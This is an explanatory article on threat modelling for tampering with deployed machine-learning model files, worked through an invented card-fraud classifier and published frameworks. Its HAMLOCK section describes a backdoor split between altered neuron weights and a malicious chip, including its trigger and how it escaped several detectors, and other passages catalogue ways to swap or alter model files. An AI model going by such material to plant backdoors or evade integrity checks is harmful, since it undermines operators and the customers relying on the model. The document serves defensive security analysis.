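# Threat modelling for tampering with deployed machine learning model files

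## Model files, serving systems and threat models

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as card payments into fraudulent and legitimate ones. In machine learning, a training program produces the sorting rule by adjusting a large set of numbers until the outputs fit past examples well enough. The operator saves the result as a file. In production, meaning live use with real customers, another program loads the file and uses it to answer requests. The stored numbers determine most of what the classifier does, so anyone who can overwrite the file can alter the classifier's decisions without changing the application's code. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a public guide to securing AI systems, lists tampering with a deployed model among the threats that any organisation running its own model has to consider. Security engineers look for such weaknesses through threat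 modelling. They write a structured account of a system, what can go wrong with it and what they will do about it, and then check their work.

### What training leaves behind

The simplest kind of fraud classifier takes a few facts about a payment, written as numbers x₁ to xₙ (the amount, say, or the hours since the card's last use), and computes a weighted sum:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The model then converts the sum, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training sets the values of w₁ to wₙ and b. Textbooks call b a bias and only w₁ to wₙ weights, but here "weights" includes b.

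Suppose the operator blocks every payment that scores above 0.9. A payment with z = 3 scores 0.95, so the system blocks it. If someone lowers the stored value of b by 1, without changing the program or any other stored number, the same payment has z = 2, scores 0.88 and goes through.

Real networks stack many such sums in layers, with simple non-linear steps in between, so the number of weights grows quickly. *Save, serialize, and export models*, Kovelamudi and Chollet's guide to the neural-network library Keras, builds a small example with 784 inputs and three layers. It has 54,725 weights, which take up about 214 kilobytes. Nobody could tell from reading those numbers which decisions they encode.

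A model file usually holds the architecture (which layers the model has and how they connect) as well as the weights, because the weights cannot be used without it. The standard Keras file is a zip archive with a text file for the architecture, a second file for the weights and a third for details such as the library's version. It can also hold the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), which is needed only to resume training. Kovelamudi and Chollet save a model in this format, reload it and confirm that the copy's predictions match the original's on 128 test inputs. The file is therefore enough to reproduce the model's behaviour unless the developers wrote custom layers. The archive does not carry the code for those layers, so the loading program has to supply it.

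*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes formats ranging from files that contain only weights to files from which the loading program rebuilds whole software objects. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) sorts the formats of five popular frameworks by whether the file alone is enough to restore the model and whether it describes the model as data or stores program objects directly. The table gives a selection from the 2025 survey.

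| Format | What the file holds | How it represents the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keras archive | Architecture, weights, training configuration | Data, though some layers can embed code |
| Keras weights file | Weights only | Data |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Graph of computations, weights | Data |
| PyTorch, whole model | The model object with its weights | Program objects |
| scikit-learn, pickle | The model object with its weights | Program objects |
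| ONNX | Graph built from a fixed list of operations, weights | Data |
| XGBoost, JSON | The trained model, without some training settings | Data |

The last column matters for security because loading certain formats can run code that the file contains.

### How a serving program uses the file

A serving program keeps a model ready and answers requests for predictions. It must first turn the stored file back into a usable object in memory, which *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) defines as deserialization. Serialization is the reverse step, performed when the model is saved. Once the model is loaded, the program normally works from memory and does not need to read the file again. A load event is a restart, refresh or deployment at which the program reads the file.

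NVIDIA's *Model Management*, part of the documentation for the serving program Triton, describes three modes for loading models. By default, Triton loads every model in its repository at start-up and ignores later changes to the files. In the second mode, an operator loads and unloads models by explicit command. In the third, Triton checks the repository at intervals and reloads whatever has changed. NVIDIA advises against this mode in production because a check may happen while a change is only partly complete. TorchServe, another serving program, also restricts changes by default. According to PyTorch's *Model API Control*, users cannot register or delete models once TorchServe is running unless the operator has enabled that option.

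The file on disk and the model in memory can therefore differ. According to NVIDIA's documentation, once Triton has fully loaded a model, an operator can change or delete nearly everything in that model's directory while the server keeps running. If an attacker overwrites the file on Monday, the change may not affect any decisions until a restart on Thursday. If the operator notices on Friday and restores the correct file, every host that restarted on Thursday will keep using the bad copy until it next loads the model. An investigator who examines only the disk learns what the next restart will load, which may not be the model customers are using now.

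Users may not see an interruption when the model changes. In Triton's checking mode, a successful reload replaces the old model without loss of service, and a failed reload leaves the old model in place.

A deployed model may consist of several files. Each Triton model has its own directory, which can hold a configuration file and a list of labels that names each numbered output.

### An invented card-fraud system

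The following system is invented. A training job produces a fraud classifier and writes the model file to a model registry, a service that stores each version of the model and records which versions the company has approved for use. A release job copies the approved version to a storage bucket, a named container for files in a cloud service. Six serving hosts, the machines that run the serving program, load the file from the bucket at start-up. They score each card payment from 0 to 1 and block any that score above 0.9.

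OWASP recommends starting by drawing the system's flow, listing what exists at each step and assigning an owner to each item. In a review of the model file, the most useful thing to list is who has permission to write to it.

| Stage | What it holds | Who may write there |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry | All versions of the model file and the approval record | Data scientists |
| Storage bucket | A copy of the approved version | The release job |
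| Six serving hosts | The serving program and the model in memory | Administrators |

Larger organisations divide the work among more roles. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists eight around a machine-learning system, including one engineer who handles the automated release process and monitoring and another who oversees operations across teams. The example needs only three writers, who already belong to different parts of the company.

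The hosts read the bucket only at start-up, so a new version has no effect until they restart. If they restart one at a time, a payment's score can depend on which host handles it until all of them have restarted. That happens in every ordinary release, so a mismatch between hosts is weak evidence of an attack.

### The four questions

Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to bring out security and privacy concerns. The team works on a representation, such as a drawing or a list, which is easy to change. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, although some security people also use the word for the attacker.

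Most current methods follow four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do well enough? In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) argues that variations in the wording matter. He prefers "what are we working on?" to "what are we building?" because "building" suggests that the team must analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* keeps "building" and places the exercise in the design phase, before anyone writes code, but also recommends updates whenever the architecture changes. Shostack's wording better fits a classifier already in service, because the company is reviewing one part of a live system, the route of the model file.

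Teams usually answer the question **"What are we building?"** with a data-flow diagram. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a paper on threat modelling for applications built around language models, reports that all styles of diagram share four kinds of element: processes, data stores, data flows and external entities (people or systems outside the design that exchange data with it). Security engineers add trust boundaries, which mark where data passes between parts controlled by different people or running with different privileges. In *Threat Modeling*, an early Microsoft article on the method, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that these are the most subjective element. They note that people who trust a dentist with their teeth would not let the dentist change their spark plugs. Trust is always specific to a task. In the fraud system, the company trusts its data scientists to write to the registry,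 but not to the hosts.

Hernan and colleagues also offer some rules for a sound diagram. Data does not come from nowhere, so every store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. Nor does data jump from a person's head to a disk, so there must be a process in between. And similar elements inside one trust boundary can share one symbol. On these rules the fraud system comes out as three processes (the training job, the release job and the serving program, with one symbol for all six hosts), two stores (registry and bucket) and three external entities: the data scientists, the administrators and the payment network. Eight flows connect them:

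- from the data scientists to the training job
- from the training job to the registry
- from the registry to the release job
- from the release job to the bucket
- from the bucket to the serving program
- from the administrators to the serving program
- from the payment network to the serving program, and back again

Trust boundaries lie between the registry and the bucket and between the bucket and the hosts, because different parties have write access on each side. A third lies where payments enter from outside. Microsoft's rule is that every flow across a boundary needs authentication (who is sending it), authorisation (whether they are allowed to send it) and validation (whether the content is acceptable).

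The drawing omits the past payments that the training job learns from. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) includes training data stores in the scope of a threat model, and called poisoned data the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. A review of the whole system should surely include these stores, but a review of the model file can note the omission and begin where the file is created. The same guidance is meant to supplement ordinary threat modelling, and warns that neglected conventional weaknesses make the machine learning parts easier to attack. An unprotected storage bucket is one such weakness.

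**What can go wrong?** When people brainstorm threats, they tend to think of attacks they already know. STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced at Microsoft in 1999, is meant to counter that habit. Hernan and colleagues pair each type with the property it violates. The everyday examples below follow Microsoft's page and an older chart by Shostack.

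| Threat type | Property it violates | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An intruder forges a login token and enters as a customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the amount of a transfer on its way to the bank |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies placing an order, and the shop has no log to settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An employee puts the customer list on a public website |
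| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker floods a site with requests until real users cannot reach it |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user gains an administrator's rights through a badly configured role |

The team then goes through the diagram element by element. In the scheme of Hernan and colleagues, all six threat types apply to processes, while stores and flows are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. External entities are open only to spoofing and repudiation. The fraud system therefore raises 54 questions: 18 about processes, 6 about stores, 24 about flows and 6 about external entities. Without the rule about sharing symbols, each of the six hosts would have its own symbol and the total would be 144.

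Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, counts this growth among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with its dependence on a good diagram. More seriously, he objects that the six categories leave out who is acting and whether that person had permission. A data scientist who deliberately registers a bad model has broken no access rule. Beyer is proposing a rival method, so he has reason to stress the gap. Hernan and colleagues do note that attackers may be insiders with legitimate access, but only in their commentary, not in the checklist. A team that fills in the table mechanically could miss the case, which is why the list of permitted writers belongs next to the diagram.

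**What are we going to do about it?** Shostack names four options: reduce a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Eliminating a risk can be the cheapest option. In his example, a company collects pictures of identity documents at sign-up and never uses them again. If it stops collecting them, it has no pictures to protect.

No team can treat 54 questions as equally urgent, and STRIDE doesn't rank them. Teams usually rank threats by risk, a judgement that combines how likely a threat is over a stated period with how much harm it would do. OWASP describes a grid of likelihood against severity, and Microsoft adds that a team should consider how difficult the attack is and which defences already exist. A ranking needs both likelihood and harm. A serving host that crashes every month and recovers in a minute is a likely threat that does little harm, whereas a replaced fraud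 model might occur only once in many years but let stolen cards through for weeks. OWASP's guide also mentions companies that defend against attacks that reconstruct training data, even though their training data is not sensitive. Such attacks are possible, but they would do too little harm to those companies to justify the expense of preventing them.

**Did we do well enough?** In the Manifesto, the question is whether the job was "good enough"; Shostack keeps "a good job", arguing that "good enough" is hard to assess and draws attention away from the longer term. Neither wording supplies a measure. Hernan and colleagues conceded that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, and that a team cannot prove a system secure by examining its parts, since some threats appear only when the parts are combined. Microsoft recommends that developers and security staff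 review the threat model together, confirm that each defence addresses its intended threat, and check that the diagram still matches the system. If the invented company's hosts had once loaded their model directly from the registry, a diagram from that time would not show the bucket, and nobody working from it would ask who can write to the bucket.

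## What counts as tampering with a deployed model file

Tampering in STRIDE's sense can happen to any data, so a review of the model file needs a narrower definition that tells the team which incidents it has to plan for. In what follows, tampering with a deployed model file means a change that meets three conditions:

1. Nobody with authority over the deployed model authorised it.
2. It alters what the serving program loads as its model, either now or at the next load event.
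3. It happens after the operator approved the model for use.

Whether a change is authorised depends on the change itself, not on the person or account that makes it. In the invented fraud system, the release job may write to the storage bucket only to copy the approved version there. If an intruder takes over the job's account and uploads a different file, the change is unauthorised even though the access rules permit the write. Motive doesn't matter either, so an engineer who copies the wrong file into the bucket by accident has also made an unauthorised change. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* likewise lists mistakes under tampering when it explains what integrity checks are for.

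Under the second condition, overwriting the bucket's copy counts even before the hosts restart, but overwriting a retired version in the registry doesn't, as long as no host will ever load it. A change can meet this condition without altering any prediction. The third condition gives the operator something to compare a file against, because there is no agreed version before approval.

### How published definitions differ

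MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Technique AML.T0018, *Manipulate AI Model*, is the direct manipulation of a model to change its behaviour or introduce malicious code. It has three forms. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Form in ATLAS | What the attacker changes | Possible result in the fraud system |
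|---|---|---|
| Poison AI Model | Weights | One kind of stolen-card payment scores too low |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | Layers, or processing steps before and after them | An added step caps every score at 0.89, so nothing is ever above 0.9 |
| Embed Malware | Code inside the model file | Scores stay correct while the host sends card data to the attacker |

MITRE's *Poison AI Model* includes direct changes to the weights, training on poisoned data, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and other interference with training. Much of that can happen before anyone approves the model, so the category is wider than the strict definition. According to MITRE's *Modify AI Model Architecture*, a change to the architecture may leave the model unable to predict certain classes or make it cost more to run. An attacker can also insert a separate network to create a backdoor, a hidden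 change that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. According to MITRE's *Embed Malware*, a model with malicious code in its file may still work as expected, so a definition that required wrong predictions would miss this third form.

OWASP classifies model poisoning by where it happens. Its *4. Runtime conventional security threats* defines "direct runtime model poisoning" as altering the model's parameters within the live system. The entry adds that an attacker can also change the model's behaviour, or deny its service, by compromising the logic that handles inputs and outputs. The entry does not mention malicious code in the file. OWASP puts altering parameters in the engineering environment under a separate heading, development-environment model poisoning. Overwriting the approved version in the fraud company's registry, where the data scientists work,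 would probably fall under the development heading, whereas writing the same file to the bucket would be runtime poisoning. On the strict definition both are tampering, because both replace a version the company had already approved.

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has no obvious place for tampering with a deployed model file. It puts poisoning at the training stage and evasion and privacy attacks at deployment, and it leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. Someone who overwrites a model file in a storage bucket changes the model's parameters, as in poisoning, but does so after training and through the platform. A team that took its list of threats only from this taxonomy could easily overlook such an attack.

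*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019), a paper on detecting changes to classifiers on remote devices, comes closest to the strict definition. It defines an attack as any action on a model's weights by anyone other than the model's creator or operator. This includes accidents and well-meant changes, but leaves out changes to the architecture, embedded code and label list. It is unclear whether the definition covers a rogue employee who uses the operator's access against the operator's wishes.

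Their paper also contains a formal criterion, which doesn't always agree with their first definition. A model is stable over a period if its label for each possible input never changes during that period. In one experiment, Le Merrer and Trédan set every weight below 0.003 to zero in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its accuracy on the test images stayed at 98.49%, so testing didn't reveal a change that counts as an attack under their first definition. Judging by labels makes sense in their setting, where the owner can only send queries to a distant device, but an operator who holds the file can compare it directly with the original.

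### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks can cause similar losses without meeting the three conditions.

| Attack | Asset | When | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the deployed model file | The approved model | After approval | Ability to change what the serving program loads |
| Training-data poisoning | Training examples or their labels | Before or during training | Influence over some of the data |
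| Adversarial inputs | The individual decision; the model stays as it was | During use | Ability to submit or alter inputs |
| Model theft | The secrecy of the model | Usually during use | Read access to the model, or many queries |
| Adoption of a malicious model | A model that the victim has yet to approve | Before approval | Control of the model at its supplier or in transit |

Poisoned data can arrive through a supplier or, as MITRE's *Poison Training Data* notes, from an intruder who is already inside the system. In OWASP's example, which fits the fraud company well, a poisoned model marks a payment as legitimate because it is for one specific amount. An attacker could produce that behaviour by planting training examples, by supplying a model that already has it, or by overwriting the approved file, and the weights could in principle be identical each time. Separating the attacks is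 useful because they call for different defences. The company can catch an overwritten file by comparing the loaded file with the approved copy. But if the training data or the supplier's model was bad, the approved copy is bad too, and the comparison finds no difference.

Adversarial inputs do not change the model file. MITRE's *Evade AI Model* describes data crafted so that a model fails to identify its contents correctly, and OWASP's *2. Input threats* classes such attacks as threats that work through inputs to a deployed system. A fraudster who adjusts the size and timing of payments until they score below 0.9 needs only a way to make payments. Restoring the correct model file would not stop the fraud, because the hosts are already using that file.

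Tampering requires changing the model file, so theft alone does not count. OWASP distinguishes an attacker who breaks in and copies the parameters from one who reconstructs the model through normal use. Some attackers infer parts of it from response times or a device's power consumption. A thief can then experiment on the copy, away from the operator's monitoring, until they find an input that works against the original. Theft may therefore come before another attack, but it does not by itself change any of the company's decisions.

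The line between tampering and training-data poisoning is hardest to draw for models that keep learning in service, which OWASP mentions as an exception to the usual separation of training from live use. Suppose the fraud-detection company retrained its model every night and released the result automatically. A fraudster who fed it misleading payments would change the deployed weights long after the first approval. This would still be poisoning, because each new version would come from the authorised procedure. But the company approved only the procedure and never checks individual versions, so the third condition does little to distinguish tampering from poisoning here.

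### Hard cases

**An old but genuine version.** An intruder replaces version 8 of the fraud-detection model with version 7, which the company itself trained, approved and used until last month. This is tampering if "approved" means that a specific version is approved for current use. Checking the digital signature (a value that lets others check who approved a file and that it is unchanged) would not reveal the replacement, because version 7 still has a valid one. The intruder may also know from experience which payments version 7 lets through. OWASP recommends deployment tools that can roll back a failed release. An administrator who uses them under the company's procedure has authority to do so, but an intruder who runs the same command meets all three conditions for tampering.

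The intruder can get the same result less noticeably by stopping the release job just before version 8 is due, so that the hosts go on loading version 7. The strict definition excludes this case because nobody has altered a file.

Swapping the names in a model's label list counts as tampering if the serving program loads that list with the model. In a fraud classifier with two outputs, for example, the swap reverses every decision without changing the weights.

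The 0.9 threshold falls under the definition if the company keeps it in a settings file that the serving program loads with the model, but not if it is kept in the payment application's own settings. Either way, changing it can have exactly the same effect as changing a weight. A score above 0.9 corresponds to a weighted sum z above ln 9, or about 2.20. Lowering the stored value of b by 1 lets through every payment whose original z was above 2.20 but no higher than 3.20. Raising the threshold to about 0.961 and leaving b unchanged lets through the same payments.

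ATLAS and OWASP can both cover such changes, ATLAS as added post-processing and OWASP as compromised output logic. OWASP also warns that changing any file a model needs to run, including its configuration, can introduce malicious behaviour or make the model perform worse. Le Merrer and Trédan's first definition excludes a swapped label list because the weights stay the same, but their test of returned labels would detect the swap at the first query.

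An authorised data scientist trains a new version with a backdoor, the company approves it without noticing, and the release job copies it to the bucket. This is not tampering, because the harmful change came before approval. If the data scientist may approve versions alone, no access or approval rule prevents the release. If the company requires a second person's approval and the data scientist bypasses this, the release is unauthorised and the strict definition of tampering applies. In ATLAS, the retrain counts as poisoning in either case.

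An attacker alters the weights in memory after the serving program has loaded them. The file and what the program loaded from it are both correct, so the second condition fails. OWASP's entry still covers this case because it concerns parameters within the live system. The change lasts only until the weights are next loaded.

**Unapproved compression.** An administrator compresses the model to save memory and tells nobody. This counts as tampering under the strict definition. Le Merrer and Trédan also describe compression, fine-tuning and quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits) as standard operations that become attacks once the operator has deployed the model. Good intentions are a poor test because a well-meant change can still alter the model's answers. In their results, simulated 8-bit quantization moved one network's accuracy from 98.49% to 98.51%, while setting small weights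 to zero lowered it to 97.49%. A fraud company could not tell from either average which payments would now get a different answer. If the release process routinely compresses every model, the company should approve the compressed file, because the hosts will load that file.

### HAMLOCK: a backdoor divided between model and chip

The hardest case involves the machine that runs the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor whose two halves do little harm separately. The paper covers small devices that use specialised chips, often from outside manufacturers, and excludes ordinary processors and graphics chips.

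The attacker changes the weights of up to three neurons so that they give unusually high values when a trigger appears in an image. In the experiments, the trigger was a 3×3-pixel square. A malicious manufacturer also adds two small circuits to the chip. One monitors the altered neurons, using only the sign of each value or the bits that record its rough size. When these values indicate the trigger, the other circuit adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's chosen class. On a normal chip, the altered model still classifies images with the trigger correctly.

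Amgain and colleagues tested image classifiers on four standard datasets. Without the circuits, the classifiers assigned at most 0.6% of triggered images to the attacker's class. With the circuits, the attack succeeded every time when it used one neuron and 93% to 100% of the time when it used three. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 2.8 percentage points.

Tests with two backdoor detection tools, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, do not show that dividing the attack made it harder to find. The tools found none of the altered models, but they also missed every model with DFBA, a conventional backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison.

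Two other detectors, which look at a model's internal values to pick out triggered inputs, scored between 0.89 and 1 against DFBA but about 0.5 against HAMLOCK, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in the HAMLOCK test, the altered model ran without the malicious circuits and classified the triggered images correctly. The result is good evidence that checking the model alone will not reveal the attack, but much weaker evidence about whether somebody could detect it in the complete device in operation. Amgain and colleagues also tested two detectors that see only inputs and outputs on the complete system. These did little better than guessing, but in most tests they did no better against DFBA.

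There is even less evidence about the chip. Design software estimated that the circuits add at most 0.1% to the area and up to 3.4% to the power, depending on the chip. The paper argues that such small circuits would escape hardware inspection, but its experiments did not include any inspection methods. It also acknowledges that there have been no widespread incidents involving such chips.

Under the strict definition, this counts as tampering only if the weights are altered after the model is approved. In one scenario, the victim downloads a model that already contains the altered weights and sends it to the malicious manufacturer, so the change comes too early to count. In the other, the victim trains a clean model and the manufacturer alters its weights afterwards. This is tampering, even though the change would be almost harmless on a chip without the malicious circuits. The circuits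 fall outside the definition in both scenarios because they are not part of what the serving program loads as its model.

Comparing the weights in the finished device with the originals would expose the second scenario, but Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to recover the weights from the returned hardware. Swarup Bhunia, one of the co-authors, argues in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* for checking the manufactured chip for hidden circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

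### Cases to include anyway

The strict definition is useful for deciding whether a particular file is the one the operator approved. It is too narrow to set the limits of a threat model, because an attacker can often get the same result from the same position by changing something else. For example, an intruder with an administrator's account on a serving host may be able to change the model file, the threshold or the program's memory.

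| Case outside the strict definition | Should the threat model include it? |
|---|---|
| Someone blocks the release of a new version | Yes. It keeps an outdated model in use without changing a file |
| Someone changes a threshold stored outside the model | Yes. It can reproduce the effect of a changed weight exactly |
| An authorised engineer releases a backdoored retrain | Yes. The engineer already has the access that an intruder would need to obtain |
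| Someone changes the weights only in memory | Yes. A correct file on disk would give false reassurance |
| The operator adopts a model that is already malicious | Yes. Every later comparison would use the bad version as its standard |
| A malicious chip alters the model's outputs | Yes, if an outside manufacturer supplies a specialised chip for the model |

The fraud company runs its model on ordinary servers, so it can record the absence of specialised chips as an assumption and revisit it if its hardware changes. Training-data poisoning, adversarial inputs and model theft belong in a review of the whole system because they involve different assets and forms of access. If a team covered them all under "tampering", its list would be too broad to be useful for working out who can change the model file.

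## How a threat model identifies the threat

Once a team knows which changes count as tampering, it needs to find where in its own system they could happen. It lists its assets, draws them in a diagram, marks who can write to each one, goes through the STRIDE checklist and writes down the threats it finds. The fraud system is small enough to illustrate the whole process.

### From a list of assets to a written threat

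The asset list should name each copy of the model separately, because the company keeps several copies in places with different protection. For the fraud system, the list should include the approved version in the registry, the approval record, the copy in the bucket, the model in each host's memory, the label list and the 0.9 threshold. It should also include older versions, since an intruder could put one back into use. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) analysed a healthcare system that uses machine learning, and one of the four experts who reviewed the work suggested drawing the deployed model separately from the older ones.

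The team then has to choose a symbol for the stored model, which determines the questions it will ask later. Jaal and Bahsi found two earlier diagrams that show the model as an external entity. STRIDE applies only spoofing and repudiation to external entities, so a team working from either diagram would never ask who can alter the model. Jaal and Bahsi instead draw the model registry as a data store, and all four experts agreed with this choice. Like a database, the registry answers requests and does not normally open connections itself.

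Their own diagram, though, leaves out the program that loads the model and the flow that carries the file to that program, where an attacker could swap the file. It shows the hospital's central system sending patient data straight to the registry and receiving predictions back, but the registry is a store and cannot calculate predictions. The fraud company's diagram includes both the program and the flow.

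Next, the team marks who can write to each store and who controls each flow. It should take these names from the access settings, not from memory. If a former contractor's account can still write to the bucket, the team should include the contractor.

Jaal and Bahsi save work at this stage by trusting everything inside a boundary and examining only the elements with a flow that crosses one. The result then depends on where the boundaries are drawn. Suppose the fraud team draws its boundary between the release job and the bucket. No flow to or from the registry crosses it, so the team would not examine the registry, even though any data scientist could overwrite an approved version there. Moving the boundary one step earlier, between the registry and the release job, would bring the registry back into the review. Two of the experts remarked that the healthcare model covers insiders too thinly.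 Jaal and Bahsi answered that such threats are not specific to machine learning, but conceded that they could reconsider them. An insider with write access may have the shortest route to a model file, so the team should examine the registry and the bucket wherever the boundaries are drawn.

The model file passes through two data stores and four data flows between the training job and the hosts. The analyst applies the tampering category of STRIDE to each of these six elements by asking whether an attacker could alter the file there.

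| Element | Tampering question |
|---|---|
| Flow from the training job to the registry | Can anyone use this route to replace a version that already has approval? |
| Registry | Can anyone overwrite the approved version, or mark a different one as approved? |
| Flow from the registry to the release job | Can anyone make the job fetch a different file? |
| Flow from the release job to the bucket | Can anyone alter the file while the job copies it? |
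| Bucket | Can anyone but the release job write here? |
| Flow from the bucket to the serving program | Can anyone make a host load a file from somewhere else? |

The scheme of Hernan and colleagues also applies information disclosure and denial of service to the same six elements, which adds another 12 questions. It does not apply repudiation to stores, but Jaal and Bahsi do. For a model file they are surely right, because a company that finds a bad version in its bucket will need to know who put it there.

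The team can drop some of these questions because of what it knows about its system, so it has to write its assumptions down. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) gives the example of an energy company that trains a model on readings from its power stations. It splits tampering with the training data into two branches, one where an attacker injects false readings and one where an attacker changes the labels on genuine readings. The recording devices sign the readings, so the analyst can delete the first branch. The second has to stay because the company adds the labels after the devices have signed. A model file can have the same weakness. If the fraud company's training job signed only the weights, the signature would not protect a label list that the release job added later.

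What remains goes into a register, with each threat written as an actor, an action, an asset and a consequence. Here are a useful entry and a useless one for the fraud system:

- **Useful:** An intruder using the release job's account overwrites the approved model file in the storage bucket, so that after the next restart the hosts let through payments from one batch of stolen cards.
- **Useless:** The model could be tampered with.

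An engineer can tell from the useful entry which account to restrict and which file to check, and a manager can begin to estimate the loss. The useless entry is true, but nobody could test it, rank it or say when they had dealt with it.

Vague entries are common. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industry case study, reports on a team that used STRIDE and documented 27 threats. The assessors judged none of them wrong, but marked 15 as having insufficient information, a label they reserved for threats without an attack scenario or a weakness to exploit. They added that the team had not been careless. A study of one team cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that a reviewer who looks only for errors will let vague entries through.

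Many real entries fall in between. Jaal and Bahsi's "model replacement" entry specifies an action (replacing the whole model with a malicious one), an asset and a weakness (poor access control in the registry). But its actor is just "attackers" and its consequence is a risk to patient safety and treatment. The entry would have been better if it had used the more specific example from their discussion, a diagnosis changed from critical disease to normal.

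### Husky AI: a complete threat model

Embrace the Red's blog post *Threat modeling a machine learning system* (2020) applies the procedure to Husky AI, a small working system the blog's author built around a classifier that decides whether an uploaded picture shows a husky. The post's diagram covers a public web interface, the stored model file, training pictures downloaded through Bing, and the notebook (a document that combines code with its results) used to develop the model.

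The author drew the system in Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which proposes threats automatically for each element. It produced 96. The post acknowledges that engineers often complain about so much noise and that the proposals repeat themselves, but defends the tool because it brings up issues that people forget. The author also recommends informal whiteboard sessions that aim for at least one threat in each STRIDE category for every asset. The published register contains 19 threats, spread over six core assets, and the author picked out nine machine-learning threats to test with real attacks:

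- three ways of finding or making pictures that the classifier gets wrong (the author added one of these later)
- theft of the model
- modification of the stored model file
- an attacker's denial of having modified it
- a poisoned software library from a third party
- changes to the training pictures on disk
- malicious code in the notebook

For each threat, the register lists the STRIDE categories, a short description, a judgement of the existing defences and an idea for a test. The table shows the entries that concern the model file, along with two neighbouring entries for comparison.

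| Threat | STRIDE categories | Existing defences |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker reads the model | Information disclosure | Accepted risk |
| Attacker modifies the stored model file and denies it | Tampering, spoofing, denial of service, repudiation | Weak mitigation |
| Attacker denies modifying the model file | Repudiation | Not mitigated |
| Attacker alters the training pictures on disk | Tampering | Partially mitigated |
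| Attacker modifies the notebook | Tampering, elevation of privilege, information disclosure | Apparently strong enough |

The author accepts the risk that the model file could be stolen, because the weights would already have been public if not for an upload limit on the code-sharing site GitHub. For modification, the author suggests signing the file or storing its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), and asks whether the application logs access at all. The author later carried out the modification attack as an experiment and revisited the hash check and logging as defences.

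Denial appears in the entry on modification and again in its own entry. This repetition is useful because modification and denial need different remedies. A hash check can reveal that somebody changed the file, but to find out who did it, the operator needs a log that the attacker cannot edit. A good test is proposed for the denial entry, in which a tester gains access, retrains the model with a backdoor, and sees whether anybody can prove it.

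The entry "attacker modifies persisted model file" has only two of the four parts of a useful entry, the action and the asset. It does not say which attacker or what would follow. That hardly matters in a one-person project, but in the fraud company, the person who reads the entry may never have met the person who wrote it, and "attacker" could mean a customer, a data scientist or somebody who has stolen an administrator's password. Embrace the Red also does not report any outside check of the list. The same person built the system, chose the threats and planned the tests, so the post shows that the procedure can identify tampering with a model file, but not how often it does or what else that person overlooked.

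### Where general methods stop

Husky AI easily fits the modified model file into STRIDE, but has more difficulty with adversarial inputs, which it calls perturbation attacks. Its text puts them under spoofing, while its register puts a closely related threat under tampering. This difference makes sense because a stored model is a file, and reviewers have long asked who can overwrite a file. An adversarial input is an ordinary request from an ordinary user, so it has no obvious place in a list of security violations.

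So a general method like STRIDE is enough to find the overwritten store, but not to finish the entry, because its six categories don't cover what changed weights do. Staff can work out the loss from an altered price list by reading the new price, but nobody can read a changed weight that way. A team that knows only STRIDE might assume that a damaged model would fail visibly and that ordinary monitoring would catch it within the hour. It would not think of a model that keeps its average accuracy but misjudges one kind of payment, or of a file that produces correct scores while running an attacker's code. Someone taking part has to know about these attacks, or the team has to look them up in a catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

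Microsoft's 2019 guidance was an early attempt to identify threats specific to AI. In it, Marshall and colleagues list 11, with examples and defences for most of them. None describes an attacker who overwrites a model that the operator has already approved and put into production, though three come close.

| Entry in the 2019 guidance | What the attacker does | Where it differs from overwriting the approved model |
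|---|---|---|
| Attacking the ML supply chain (no. 9) | Poisons a model in a public collection from which others download | The victim has not yet adopted the model |
| Backdoor machine learning (no. 10) | Trains a model for a client and delivers one with hidden faults | The harmful change comes before the client's approval |
| Exploiting software dependencies (no. 11) | Uses an ordinary flaw in the software beneath the model | The flaw might give access to the file, but in this entry the attacker leaves the algorithms alone |

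The entry on backdoors comes closest, since it gives a compromised software-update mechanism as a traditional parallel, and replacing a model file in production is much like sending out a false update. Another entry, "neural net reprogramming" (no. 6), concerns specially crafted queries, which don't change the file. Jaal and Bahsi cite this guidance for a threat they call "model reprogramming", but they define it as altering the model itself, which is a different attack from the one in the guidance.

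The missing entry is defensible because the guidance only supplements ordinary threat modelling, and an ordinary review of the data store would reveal the overwritten file. Marshall and colleagues also suggest a review question that fits this case exactly: if your outputs are wrong but cause no reported errors, how would you know? The gap will mostly hurt teams that use the 11 entries as their whole checklist.

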